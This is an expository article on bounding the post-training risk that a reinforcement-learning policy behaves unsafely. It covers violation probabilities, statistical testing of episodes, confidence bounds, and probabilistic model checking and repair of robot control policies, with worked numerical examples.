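# Bounding the risk that a reinforcement-learning agent behaves unsafely after learning has finished

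## What it means to bound the risk of a finished policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or control software, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent often starts with little or no knowledge of its environment. It tries an action, observes what happens, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. When learning stops, the agent has a policy, which is a fixed rule that gives its action in each situation, or the probability of each possible action.

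After training, someone must decide whether to use the policy. For a robot that works beside people, the decision depends on how likely the policy is to cause harm. A useful answer gives a number and grounds for believing it, for example that at most one run in a hundred ends in a collision. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call work at this stage post-training verification. They argue that testing alone cannot rule out rare failures. An agent is also harder to verify than, for example, an image classifier, because its actions determine which situations it meets next and small errors can build up over a long run.

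### From a policy to a probability

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state $s$ and action $a$, a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to each next state $s'$. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action, and the policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

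While the agent learns, $\pi$ keeps changing. Once it stops changing, the choice of action is just one more source of chance, and averaging over it leaves a single probability for each move between states:

$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

The result is a Markov chain, which has states and probabilities of moving between them but no decisions left to make.

The designer marks some states as unsafe, for instance every state in which the robot touches a person. An episode is one run of the agent from a starting state to an end, and the horizon $T$ is the number of steps over which the designer requires safety. The violation probability is then the chance that one episode enters an unsafe state at any point up to the horizon:

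$$p_\pi = \Pr\left(s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } t \le T\right).$$

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) calls an upper limit on this number a joint chance constraint. The constraint is "joint" because it covers the whole episode rather than each step separately. An agent with an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of a violation at each step has a 63% chance of at least one violation in a thousand steps.

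A chain with four states is small enough to solve by hand. From state A the agent goes to B with probability 0.2 and to the goal with probability 0.8. From B it falls into a fatal state with probability 0.05 and returns to A with probability 0.95. The episode ends at the goal or in the fatal state. Write $x_A$ and $x_B$ for the chance of ever reaching the fatal state from A and from B. Each equals the chance of going there directly plus the chance of going there later, by way of the other state:

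$$x_A = 0.2\,x_B, \qquad x_B = 0.05 + 0.95\,x_A.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $x_A = 0.01 + 0.19\,x_A$, so $x_A = 0.01/0.81 = 1/81$, or about 1.23%. From B the chance is $5/81$, about 6.17%. The first trip from A through B contributes $0.2 \times 0.05 = 1\%$ to the risk from A. With probability 0.19 the agent returns to A and runs the same risk again, and these later trips add the other 0.23 points. The violation probability therefore depends on the horizon. From A, it is exactly 1% over two steps, 1.19% over four steps, and 1.23% with no limit on the number of steps.

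This way of defining risk goes back to Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*. Geibel defined risk as the probability of entering a fatal state under a given policy, whereas "risk" in reinforcement learning at the time mostly meant the variance of the total reward. He then looked for good policies whose risk stays below a user-set threshold. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, developed the idea further, using the term "error states". Their risk is the violation probability defined above, but with no limit on the number of steps.

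### Why high reward does not settle the matter

Q-learning, a classic algorithm that Geibel and Wysotzki also used, shows how an agent builds a policy in small increments. The agent keeps a table of values $Q(s,a)$, its current estimates of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each time it acts, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a new state $s'$, it changes one entry:

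$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

The term $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is a new estimate of the entry's value. It is the reward just received plus the value of the best next action, which is multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$ because it lies in the future. The bracket is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and the learning rate $\alpha$ is the fraction of that difference added to the entry. For example, if the old value is 5, the reward is 1, the best next value is 10, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, then the new estimate is 10 and the entry moves from 5 to 5.5. When learning ends, the policy picks the action with the highest value in each state.

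These values are averages, so a rare disaster may barely lower them. Suppose the agent in the four-state chain has a second option at A, a ten-step detour that always reaches the goal. The reward for reaching the goal is 100, the penalty is 1 for each step and 100 for the fatal state, and there is no discounting. The detour is worth $100 - 10 = 90$. The short route takes about 1.5 steps on average and is worth about 96, even after subtracting the expected penalty for the fatal state. A learner that converges perfectly will therefore choose the short route, despite its 1.23% risk, because it has the higher expected reward.

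In this example, raising the penalty for the fatal state above 590 makes the detour the better choice, but a designer can calculate that figure only by already knowing that the risk is 1/81. Geibel and Wysotzki treated risk as a separate criterion partly because a heavy penalty may deter the agent but leaves the risk of the resulting policy unknown. In their grid-world example, the policy with the highest value exceeded the risk limit.

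The agent may also never encounter the harm while it learns. An agent that follows the short route for 50 episodes has a 54% chance of never reaching the fatal state, in which case its table contains no trace of that state. The reward also doesn't always reflect what the designer wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists cases in which a training curve rises while actual task performance falls, or a simulator rewards a physically impossible action.

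A policy with a high average reward can still fail in rare cases. *VESPA* (2026), a paper on verifying and adapting policies built from decision trees, examined six high-scoring policies for CartPole, a toy task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. All six earned close to the maximum reward, but none passed a formal safety check over 200 steps. For one of them, only 12 of $10^8$ sampled starting states led to failure. At that rate, a test of 1,000 episodes would have roughly one chance in 8,000 of catching a failure. However, the check required safety from every starting state, and most people willing to accept any risk at all would accept a violation probability of about one in eight million. The result is therefore good evidence that reward does not reveal rare failures, but much weaker evidence that these policies were too dangerous to use.

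### Expected cost is a different quantity

Much of safe reinforcement learning uses constrained MDPs, in which each unsafe event carries a cost and the agent maximises expected reward while keeping expected total cost below a threshold. Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity of this formulation to cost having the same mathematical form as reward, which lets existing theory and algorithms carry over. But Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) object in *SPoRt* that many applications need an explicit limit on the chance that an episode violates the safety requirement, and an expected cost does not supply one.

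Suppose one warehouse robot scrapes a shelf in half of its episodes, at a cost of 1 each time, and another knocks a shelf over in one episode out of 200, at a cost of 100. Both have an expected cost of 0.5, so a limit on expected cost allows both or neither, although their violation probabilities are 50% and 0.5%. The same problem arises when every violation has the same cost. A robot that spends one step in a forbidden zone in half of its episodes has the same expected number of unsafe steps as a robot that spends 50 steps there in 1% of them. Bagnell, Schneider and Zanette (2026) similarly point out in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that two policies with the same mean reward can differ greatly in their chance of a rare, very successful run.

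The two quantities do have a connection, and it runs in one direction. The chance that at least one unsafe step occurs can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, because the probability of a union of events is at most the sum of their probabilities:

$$\Pr\left(s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } t \le T\right) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{number of unsafe steps up to } T\right].$$

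Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to show that a limit on the expected count is a conservative substitute for a limit on the violation probability. If the expected count is below 0.02, the violation probability is also below 2%. However, the method will reject some acceptable policies, including that of the robot above, which enters the forbidden zone in 1% of episodes but stays there for 50 steps each time.

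The inequality also requires undiscounted costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, an unsafe step at time 600 counts for only 0.0024, so a policy that fails at that step in every episode would pass a limit of 0.01 on expected discounted cost. Averaging over time causes a similar problem. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the joint constraint with the probability of being safe at each step, averaged over the episode, and notes that a high average is necessary for safety but not sufficient. An agent with one unsafe step in every 100-step episode scores 99% on that average but has a violation probability of 100%. The paper recovers a guarantee up to a chosen horizon by tightening the constraint.

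Geibel and Wysotzki identified one special case in which expected cost equals violation probability: the agent incurs a cost of exactly 1, at most once per episode, with no discounting. In the four-state chain, a cost of 1 on entering the fatal state gives an expected cost of 1/81, the same number as before. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) build on this idea in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* to train robots under a limit on collision probability. Their cost depends only on whether the robot stayed safe for the entire episode. They also stress that the usual constraint on cumulative cost can imply a probability limit without being equivalent to it.

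### The tolerance and the error allowance

A statement about a finished policy often contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The tolerance, $\varepsilon$, is the largest probability of a violation by the agent that the people responsible will accept. The error allowance, $\delta$, is the largest accepted chance that the method produces a false bound on the violation probability. The confidence is $1 - \delta$.

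A theorem that Cloete and colleagues use makes the difference concrete. If $N$ independent episodes of a policy all turn out safe, then the violation probability is at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1 - \delta$, where

$$\delta = (1 - \varepsilon)^N.$$

After 500 safe episodes, the claim that the agent fails at most 1% of the time has an error allowance of about 0.7%. The same episodes also support the stronger claim that it fails at most 0.5% of the time, but with an error allowance of about 8%. Both claims describe the same agent, whose true violation probability is fixed. More testing changes only what an observer can justifiably say about it. Such claims are called probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantees because they are accurate to within a set margin, except with a set small probability.

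The error allowance applies to the procedure, not to any one policy. If a thousand teams each test a policy with $\delta = 1\%$, on average at most ten will announce a false bound, and those teams will not know that their bound is false. The value of $\delta$ alone also does not show how far off a false bound is. The 1/81 in the four-state chain has no error allowance because the transition probabilities were given. It would need one if the 0.05 had to be estimated from data.

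The notation varies between papers. Mestres and colleagues write $\delta$ for the tolerance, while Cloete and colleagues write $\beta$ for the error allowance.

### After learning, not during it

Pathak, Metta and Tacchella (2014), in *Is verification a requisite for safe adaptive robots?*, argued that robots with learned policies need formal methods after training because learning with several objectives at once is not enough to ensure globally safe behaviour. Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella (2018), in *Verification and repair of control policies for safe reinforcement learning*, stated the general aim as limiting the chance that the agent harms itself or its surroundings "once learning is over". They compute that risk with probabilistic model checking and repair policies whose risk is too high.

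Safety during learning is a separate requirement, and meeting it does not guarantee a safe finished policy, or vice versa. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out that an agent must enter error states repeatedly, such as car collisions or helicopter crashes, to learn a risk function like Geibel's. An agent whose final policy is safe may therefore have had many accidents while learning it. Conversely, an agent that learns only from recorded data cannot hurt anyone while it learns, because it never acts, but its finished policy may still be dangerous. For this reason, Wachi and colleagues note in their survey whether each algorithm guarantees safety during training or after convergence.

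Guarantees during learning also have to cover a policy that keeps changing. Mestres and colleagues limit how far the policy can exceed its safety constraint over $K$ successive updates. Their error allowance grows in proportion to $K$, so an allowance of one in 100,000 per update becomes 1% after a thousand updates. Their limit also includes a term for bias in the estimates, and they acknowledge that their robot experiments do not meet some of the theory's assumptions. The risk of a finished policy is easier to bound because every test episode comes from the same chain. That advantage disappears if training resumes because, as Cloete and colleagues note, a guarantee for one policy does not automatically transfer to its successor.

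Researchers have justified bounds on a finished policy's risk in five main ways. The first is to run the policy many times and count how often it fails. The second is to learn a model of the environment from data and compute the violation probability from the resulting Markov chain. The third is to use data from an older policy with a known record, called the baseline, to bound the risk of a new policy that behaves similarly enough. The fourth is to find a certificate, which is a function over states whose properties, once checked, prove a bound. The fifth is to use a shield, which enforces the limit while the agent runs by blocking or replacing actions whose estimated risk is too high.

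## Testing the finished policy and counting its failures

The most direct way to bound a policy's violation probability is to freeze the policy, run many independent episodes and count how many break the safety requirement. The tester must be able to run episodes and recognise violations, but doesn't need to know the transition probabilities or inspect the neural network that picks the actions. Because the episodes are independent and each has the same probability of a violation, the number needed for a given bound doesn't depend on how the policy works or how many parameters it has.

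The size of the environment does not matter either. *STMC* (Roohi, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that tests any black-box system it can simulate. They used it on systems with up to $10^{14}$ states, far more than tools that compute probabilities from a full model could handle at the time.

### How many clean episodes are enough

The zero-failure formula that Cloete and colleagues use, $\delta = (1-\varepsilon)^N$, comes from multiplying probabilities. If the violation probability is above $\varepsilon$, each episode ends without a violation with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and $N$ independent episodes all do so with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Solving for $N$ gives the number of clean episodes that a tester needs:

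$$N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$ the fraction is 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 clean episodes. The rule of three gives nearly the same answer by approximating $\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ as $-\varepsilon$, which is accurate for small $\varepsilon$, and $\ln 0.05$ as $-3$. After $N$ clean episodes, the 95% upper bound on the violation probability is therefore about $3/N$, which is 1% after 300 episodes and 0.1% after 3,000.

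Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra episodes compared with tightening the tolerance. Cutting $\delta$ from 5% to 0.1% raises the requirement from 2,995 episodes to 6,905, whereas a tolerance ten times smaller requires ten times as many episodes.

A policy that meets the tolerance can also easily fail the test. With a violation probability of 0.05%, half the tolerance, a policy has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 episodes without a failure. Even at a tenth of the tolerance, the chance is 74%. Failing is therefore weak evidence that a policy exceeds the tolerance, although passing is strong evidence that it meets it.

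That asymmetry affects how to read a result in *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026), which tested 25 pretrained policies from a public collection on four simulated walking and hopping robots. With both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ set to 1%, 19 of the policies failed. Passing the test requires well over 1,000 consecutive episodes without a failure. A policy that falls over once in a thousand episodes, a tenth of the tolerated rate, would fail a 1,000-episode test 63% of the time. The 19 policies therefore have no guarantee, but some may well meet the 1% tolerance.

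### When some episodes fail

A tester can allow for a few failures by using the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound after the statisticians who proposed it. If $k$ of $N$ episodes fail, the upper bound is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i} p^i (1-p)^{N-i} = \delta.$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer failures if the true violation probability is $p$. Any larger $p$ would make $k$ or fewer failures too unlikely. When $k = 0$, the sum is just $(1-p)^N$, and the equation reduces to the zero-failure bound.

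If 3 of 3,000 episodes fail, the observed failure rate is 0.1%, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 0.26%. To support a bound of 0.1%, the tester needs 4,742 episodes if one fails and 6,294 if two fail. A test that permits two failures needs about twice as many episodes as one that permits none, but it rejects fewer good policies.

### Deciding when to stop

These bounds hold only if the tester fixes the number of episodes in advance. Suppose a tester runs 2,995 episodes and accepts the policy if none fails. If any fail, the tester continues to 4,742 episodes and accepts if at most one has failed in total. If more have failed, the tester continues to 6,294 and accepts if at most two have failed in total. Each of these tests alone has an error allowance of 5%, but a policy whose violation probability is just above 0.1% has about a 9.4% chance of passing at one of the three points,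 because each extension gives it another chance to pass. Adding more stopping points raises the probability further.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets the tester check the results after every episode. The tester names a violation probability that would be good, say $p_0 = 0.0001$, and one that would be unacceptable, say $p_1 = 0.001$. After $n$ episodes with $k$ failures, the tester computes how much better $p_0$ explains the results than $p_1$:

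$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{p_0}{p_1}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{1-p_0}{1-p_1}\right)^{n-k}.$$

The ratio $\Lambda$ starts at 1. Each clean episode multiplies it by about 1.0009, and each failure divides it by 10. In a simple version of the test, the tester accepts the policy when $\Lambda$ reaches 20 and rejects it when $\Lambda$ falls to 1/20. If the true violation probability is $p_1$ or higher, the expected value of $\Lambda$ never rises above 1. A positive quantity with this property has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the 5% error allowance holds however often the tester checks $\Lambda$.

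With no failures, the test ends after 3,327 episodes, about 11% more than the fixed test requires. Each failure adds roughly 2,557 failure-free episodes to the requirement. The test saves the most episodes on bad policies. A policy that fails 1% of the time has its second failure after 200 episodes on average, and two failures that early are enough to reject it.

### Choosing among saved versions

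Developers usually save copies of the agent's policy at regular intervals during training. Suppose they save 20 versions, test each on 2,995 episodes and keep one that passes. If all 20 have violation probabilities just above 0.1%, each has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance ($1 - 0.95^{20}$) that at least one passes and the developers report a false bound with "95% confidence".

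One remedy is to give each version an error allowance of $\delta/20 = 0.0025$. The chance that any unsafe version passes is then at most the sum of the 20 allowances, which is again 5%. Each version now needs 5,989 clean episodes, about twice as many as before. The requirement grows slowly with the number of versions, and a thousand versions would need 9,899 clean episodes each.

The remedy that needs fewer episodes is to choose one version on any grounds, including earlier test results, and then run 2,995 new episodes on only that version. The error allowance stays at 5% because the new episodes played no part in the choice. But if that version fails and the developers test the runner-up, they are selecting again and must split the allowance.

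Methods that alternate between training and testing have the same problem. The SMC-ES algorithm trains a policy by trying random changes to the network's weights and moving towards those that work best. It then tests the policy, adds any failures to the set of training scenarios and trains again, until a policy passes. Curcio and colleagues use the same $\delta$ in every round, and their correctness proof applies a theorem about a single test to whichever policy passes first. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 1\%$, a single valid test needs at least 459 episodes, all without failures. If each test were that long, ten rounds could raise the chance of a false guarantee to as much as 10%.

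Their actual tests are long enough to avoid this. By the zero-failure formula, a policy that violates the 1% tolerance has at most a 0.004% chance of producing 1,000 clean episodes in a row, so the total over 200 rounds would still be below 1%. A developer who doesn't know how many rounds to expect can also correct for this explicitly by allowing $\delta/2$ for the first round, $\delta/4$ for the second and so on, which never add up to more than $\delta$. At 1% tolerance and 1% total error allowance, the tenth round would then require 1,148 clean episodes. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) also combines an evolution strategy with statistical testing to find robot controllers and the operating regions in which they are safe, so the correction matters there too.

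### The scenario approach

Counting failures does not distinguish a near miss from an easy success. The scenario approach, from control theory, can also bound how well a policy does on nearly all episodes. A scenario is one random draw of everything the agent does not control, such as its starting position and the disturbances it meets. For each scenario, the tester records a safety margin, a number that is negative if the episode breaks the requirement and larger when the agent does better.

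After $N$ scenarios, the tester takes the smallest margin observed. With confidence $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^N$, a new episode will have a margin at least that large with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all episodes had margins below the observed minimum, then all $N$ test episodes would have missed that fraction by chance, which has probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$.

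Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, applied this to a small wheeled robot that must reach a goal and swerve around a moving obstacle in a prescribed way. They started from a hand-built controller and checked that it stayed safe when they added small random changes to its commands. A reinforcement-learning agent then learned which changes, within the same limits, brought the robot to its goal faster. They tested the learned agent separately, because an agent that chooses its changes may behave differently from random noise. During training, the agent did come to favour changes near the edge of the permitted range.

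In 50 simulated episodes the learned agent's smallest margin was 0.221. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this gives $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92.3%, confidence that an episode has at most a one-in-twenty chance of falling below 0.221, which is a modest guarantee. Krasowski and colleagues set the margin to $-1$ for any violation and otherwise to a score for progress and speed, so 0.221 describes how well the robot did its task in its worst safe run, not its physical distance from danger. One run they show from the physical robot scored only 0.114, without a violation.

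The general form of the approach covers a tester who fits several numbers to the sampled scenarios and discards some scenarios that violate the constraints. If the tester fits $d$ numbers and discards $k$ scenarios, and the optimisation problem is convex (roughly, it has no misleading local optima), the bound $\varepsilon$ holds when

$$\binom{k+d-1}{k} \sum_{i=0}^{k+d-1} \binom{N}{i} \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \delta.$$

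When $d = 1$, this is the Clopper–Pearson condition, and if $k = 0$ too, it is the zero-failure condition. Each additional fitted number raises the number of scenarios required, much as an additional failure would. With ten fitted numbers and no discarded scenarios, a bound of 0.1% at 95% confidence requires about 15,700 scenarios.

The weights of a neural policy do not count towards $d$, however large the network, because training fixed them before the test began. They would count if the tester reused the training episodes as test episodes, so a policy that had no failures in the last stage of training still needs to be tested on new episodes.

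### From checking networks to retraining them

Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, extended this kind of testing to neural policies within a formal model. Their test case was Racetrack, a game in which a car must cross a grid to a goal without hitting a wall. Each command to speed up or slow down has some chance of having no effect. They first trained a neural network to drive the car, separately from the verification tool. The tool then simulated the MDP, using the network to choose an action in each state, and estimated how often the car crashed or reached the goal.

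Gros and colleagues had a formal model, so they could also compute the best possible policy and compare the network with it. A failure count alone doesn't show whether the driver was badly trained or the track is one on which even perfect driving sometimes ends in a crash. They also used the method to check whether further training improved the network, and the journal version added experiments on larger instances and different amounts of training. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that someone must supply an executable formal model of the task. The review also describes later work that used the results to improve the policies under test.

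Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, use test results to decide where the agent should train next, without a formal model. They first train an agent on camera images for 100,000 episodes with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Alongside the agent, they train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers. It gives similar situations similar lists and can turn a list back into an image.

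Prashant and Easwaran then run 1,000 episodes of the fixed policy and label each one safe or unsafe. They fit two linear functions over the compressed states to these episodes. One marks a cautious safe region, and the other marks a larger, less cautious one that contains it. They call both functions barrier certificates, though the certificates are based on sampled episodes, not a proof from a known model. States in the larger region but outside the cautious one are "tentatively unsafe". The autoencoder generates more states close to these, and the algorithm looks for starting positions that lead to them. The agent trains for another 100,000 episodes from those positions, and Prashant and Easwaran recompute the bounds.

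The table gives the method's lower and upper bounds on the violation probability for CartPole and for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The error allowance is 0.1%.

| Training | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| First 100,000 episodes only | 11% to 41% | 21% to 48% |
| Then retraining on tentatively unsafe states | 9% to 18% | 10% to 15% |
| Then the same amount of ordinary PPO | 20% to 45% | 21% to 43% |
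| Then curriculum adversarial training, a rival method | 9% to 24% | 10% to 19% |

Ordinary training for the same number of episodes barely helped, so the choice of starting positions seems to matter. On CartPole, the upper bound after retraining is below the lower bound before it, which suggests that the improvement comes from a safer policy and not only from a narrower estimate. Average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, also rose from 0.62 to 0.94 on Ant and from 0.80 to 0.96 on CartPole.

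These numbers are weak safety guarantees. An upper bound of 15% is far above any tolerance discussed so far. With the same error allowance, 1,000 episodes of a fixed policy without a failure would give a bound of 0.69%. The figures are also bounds averaged over several training runs, so they do not bound the risk of any one of the resulting policies.

There is a mathematical problem as well. Prashant and Easwaran calculate their bounds with a simplified version of the scenario formula:

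$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\left(k + d - 1 + \sqrt{2(k+d-1)\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\right).$$

With one fitted number and no violations, the simplified formula gives $\varepsilon = 0$, which no finite test can justify, whereas the full formula gives 0.69% for 1,000 episodes. The simplified formula also omits the factor $\binom{k+d-1}{k}$, which grows quickly when both $k$ and $d$ are large. The reported figures are therefore better treated as estimates than as strict bounds.

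The guarantee also depends on where episodes begin. Prashant and Easwaran assume that every initial state is safe and that the sampled episodes are representative of those in deployment. Retraining deliberately starts the agent in unusual positions, so a test of the retrained policy must use the ordinary mix of starting positions. The new test is necessary because the old bound does not automatically apply to the retrained policy, although SPoRt provides a way to derive a bound for a new policy from an old one's.

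### Whether the episodes are independent

All the bounds above multiply probabilities across episodes, which is valid only if the episodes are independent. Steps within an episode can depend on each other to any degree, because the tester counts whole episodes. The bounds may not hold if something carries over from one episode to the next, or if many episodes share a condition that the tester hasn't varied.

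Suppose a warehouse robot never fails on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth, low sunlight dazzles its camera and it fails in 5% of episodes. Its overall violation probability is 0.5%. A tester who runs all 2,995 episodes on one randomly chosen day has a 90% chance of seeing no failures and wrongly concluding that the violation probability is at most 0.1%, even though the test's stated error allowance is 5%.

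A tester can make episodes independent by having the simulator reset everything and draw fresh random conditions before each one, though the simulator may not match the conditions of use. Some dependence is useful. Roohi and colleagues deliberately spread their samples across groups of random inputs and paired opposite draws, which cut the number of samples by more than a factor of three on average when there were many groups. A tester can't simply put these samples into the zero-failure formula, because they need their own error analysis.

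The reply is less convincing for physical robots. Krasowski and colleagues, for example, assume that the distribution of the system's behaviour does not change over time, but batteries drain and joints wear. If episodes on the same day share conditions, a tester can count days instead of episodes and treat a day as failed if any episode on it fails. The chance that a day fails is at least as high as the chance that a random episode on it fails, so an upper bound on the first also bounds the second. But this makes the test much slower. Thirty days chosen at random, all without a failure, give an upper bound of 9.5% at 95% confidence, even if the robot completes a hundred episodes on each day.

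## Checking the policy against a learned model, and repairing it

A count of failures does not show which situations are dangerous or how to reduce the risk. It also makes no use of the agent's training experience, which may run to millions of steps. Each step records a state, an action and the state that followed, so an engineer can use the record to estimate the environment's transition probabilities. Combining these with the finished policy gives a Markov chain, from which the engineer can compute the probability of a violation. If it exceeds the tolerance, the engineer changes the policy and recomputes the probability.

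Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella automated this cycle of verification and repair.

### From a training log to a computed risk

The log supplies two counts: $n(s,a)$, the number of times the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, and $n(s,a,s')$, the number of those times it arrived in $s'$. Their ratio estimates the transition probability:

$$\hat P(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{n(s,a,s')}{n(s,a)}.$$

The counts are kept separate for each action because the policy changed during training. The overall frequency of moves from $s$ to $s'$ reflects a mixture of old policies, but the probability of reaching $s'$ after a given action in $s$ does not depend on which policy chose the action. Early data is therefore as valid as later data, and may be the only data from the most dangerous states. Averaging $\hat P$ over the finished policy's choices gives the estimated Markov chain.

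The engineer then states the requirement in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for statements about the probabilities of events over time. A limit of 1% on the chance of an unsafe state within 200 steps looks like this:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\le 0.01}\left[\,\text{true}\ \mathsf{U}^{\le 200}\ \text{unsafe}\,\right].$$

The letter $\mathsf{U}$ stands for "until", so the condition on its left must hold until the condition on its right comes true. Since "true" always holds, the first formula only limits the chance of reaching an unsafe state, where 0.01 is the tolerance and 200 is the horizon. A second formula, $\mathbb{P}_{\ge 0.95}[\neg\text{unsafe}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{goal}]$, requires that in at least 95% of episodes the agent reaches its goal without first entering an unsafe state. Engineers need both kinds of requirement because a robot that never moves would satisfy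 the first.

A probabilistic model checker is a program that computes whether the chain satisfies the formula. With no limit on the number of steps, it solves one linear equation per state, like the two equations for $x_A$ and $x_B$ in the four-state chain. With a horizon, it first assigns a risk of 1 to unsafe states and 0 to all others. It then recalculates each state's risk from the risks of its successors, once for every step of the horizon. *Evaluating probabilistic model checking tools for verification of robot control policies* (Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella, 2016) compares three such tools (COMICS, MRMC and PRISM) on real and simulated robots that had learned to navigate, reach and manipulate objects.

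If the risk is too high, the engineer needs to know which behaviour causes it. COMICS can produce a counterexample, which is a set of paths into unsafe states whose probabilities add up to more than the tolerance. In the four-state chain, the direct path from A through B to the fatal state has probability 1%. The path that returns to A once before reaching the fatal state has probability 0.19%, and the path that returns twice has 0.036%. The direct path alone is a counterexample if the tolerance is 0.5%, but a tolerance of 1.1% requires the first two paths. Every path ends with the move from B to the fatal state, so that move is an obvious place for a repair.

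Counterexamples are harder to work with in larger models. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) explains that finding the smallest part of a model that still violates the requirement means solving a mixed-integer linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that can take a very long time to solve. Loops, such as the one between A and B, create infinitely many paths. In *Hierarchical Abstraction for Verifiable Learning*, Pathak, Pulina and colleagues say that a counterexample can help make a policy safer under certain assumptions, such as the absence of loops.

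*Ensuring safety of policies learned by reinforcement* (2013) describes an early test of the procedure on iCub, a humanoid robot that had to reach for objects placed close to obstacles. The robot learned in a simulator, so its mistakes could do no physical damage. Model-checking tools then identified behaviour that could lead to a collision, and an automated step corrected it. The paper reports that this was feasible and "highly effective" in bounding the probability of unsafe behaviour.

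This was easier because the engineers had designed the low-level arm movements by hand, which left the agent to learn over a discrete set of states and actions that a model checker could handle. It also helped that the agent learned entirely in simulation, though a bound computed from simulated transitions applies to the physical robot only as far as the simulator is accurate.

### Repairing the policy

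A repair can change the policy's choices but not the environment's response to them. Suppose that in state B of the four-state chain the agent can either hurry, with a 9% chance of a fall, or step carefully, with a 1% chance. The policy picks each half of the time, which gives the original 5%. If it hurries only one time in eight, the chance of a fall from B drops to $0.125 \times 9\% + 0.875 \times 1\% = 2\%$. Write $f$ for this chance. The two equations for the chain then give

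$$x_A = \frac{0.2f}{0.8 + 0.2f},$$

so cutting $f$ from 0.05 to 0.02 lowers the violation probability from 1.23% to 0.50%. Careful steps still fail 1% of the time, so changes at B alone can't bring the risk below 0.25%. A stricter tolerance would require a change at A too, such as taking the safe detour more often.

The earliest automated method, called model repair, treats the adjustable probabilities as unknowns, derives a formula like the one above for the violation probability, and searches for the smallest change that meets the tolerance. For a tolerance of 0.5%, the largest acceptable $f$ is 2.01%, so the repair to 2% is close to the smallest that works. Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues point out in *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models* that in realistic models this formula becomes a ratio of very large polynomials, which limits the method to small models with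 a few adjustable probabilities.

Their 2015 alternative changes one state's probabilities at a time, without deriving the function. A model checker first computes the risk $x_s$ of every state $s$. The algorithm then finds the most probable path from the start to the unsafe states and looks on that path for a state whose probabilities it is allowed to change. It shifts some of that state's probability from riskier successors to safer ones. The model checker recomputes the risks, and the cycle repeats until the risk from the start meets the tolerance or no useful change remains. The algorithm prefers states near the end of the path because repairing them changes the risks that earlier states depend on, which could undo repairs already made to those earlier states.

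Each repair uses only local information, so it is not obvious that it can't increase the risk somewhere else. Write $P'$ for the probabilities after the repair. The algorithm accepts a change in state $s$ only if

$$\sum_{s'} P'(s' \mid s)\, x_{s'} \;<\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, x_{s'} = x_s.$$

The left side is the risk of an agent that uses the repaired probabilities for its first move and the old ones afterwards. By this condition, the agent's risk is lower than before from the repaired state and unchanged from every other state. Using the repaired probabilities for the second move as well doesn't raise the total risk, because the risk remaining after the first move is no higher than it was under the old probabilities. The same argument applies to each further move until the repaired probabilities cover the whole episode. A repair therefore lowers the risk from at least one state and raises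 it from none. In the four-state chain, the repair at B also reduces the risk from A, although no probability at A has changed.

The algorithm is not allowed to remove a possible move entirely or add a new one. Under that restriction, Pathak and colleagues prove that a policy with no remaining local repair has the lowest risk that the adjustable probabilities allow, so the greedy search can't get stuck at a policy that is only locally optimal. However, it doesn't always find the smallest change that would be enough.

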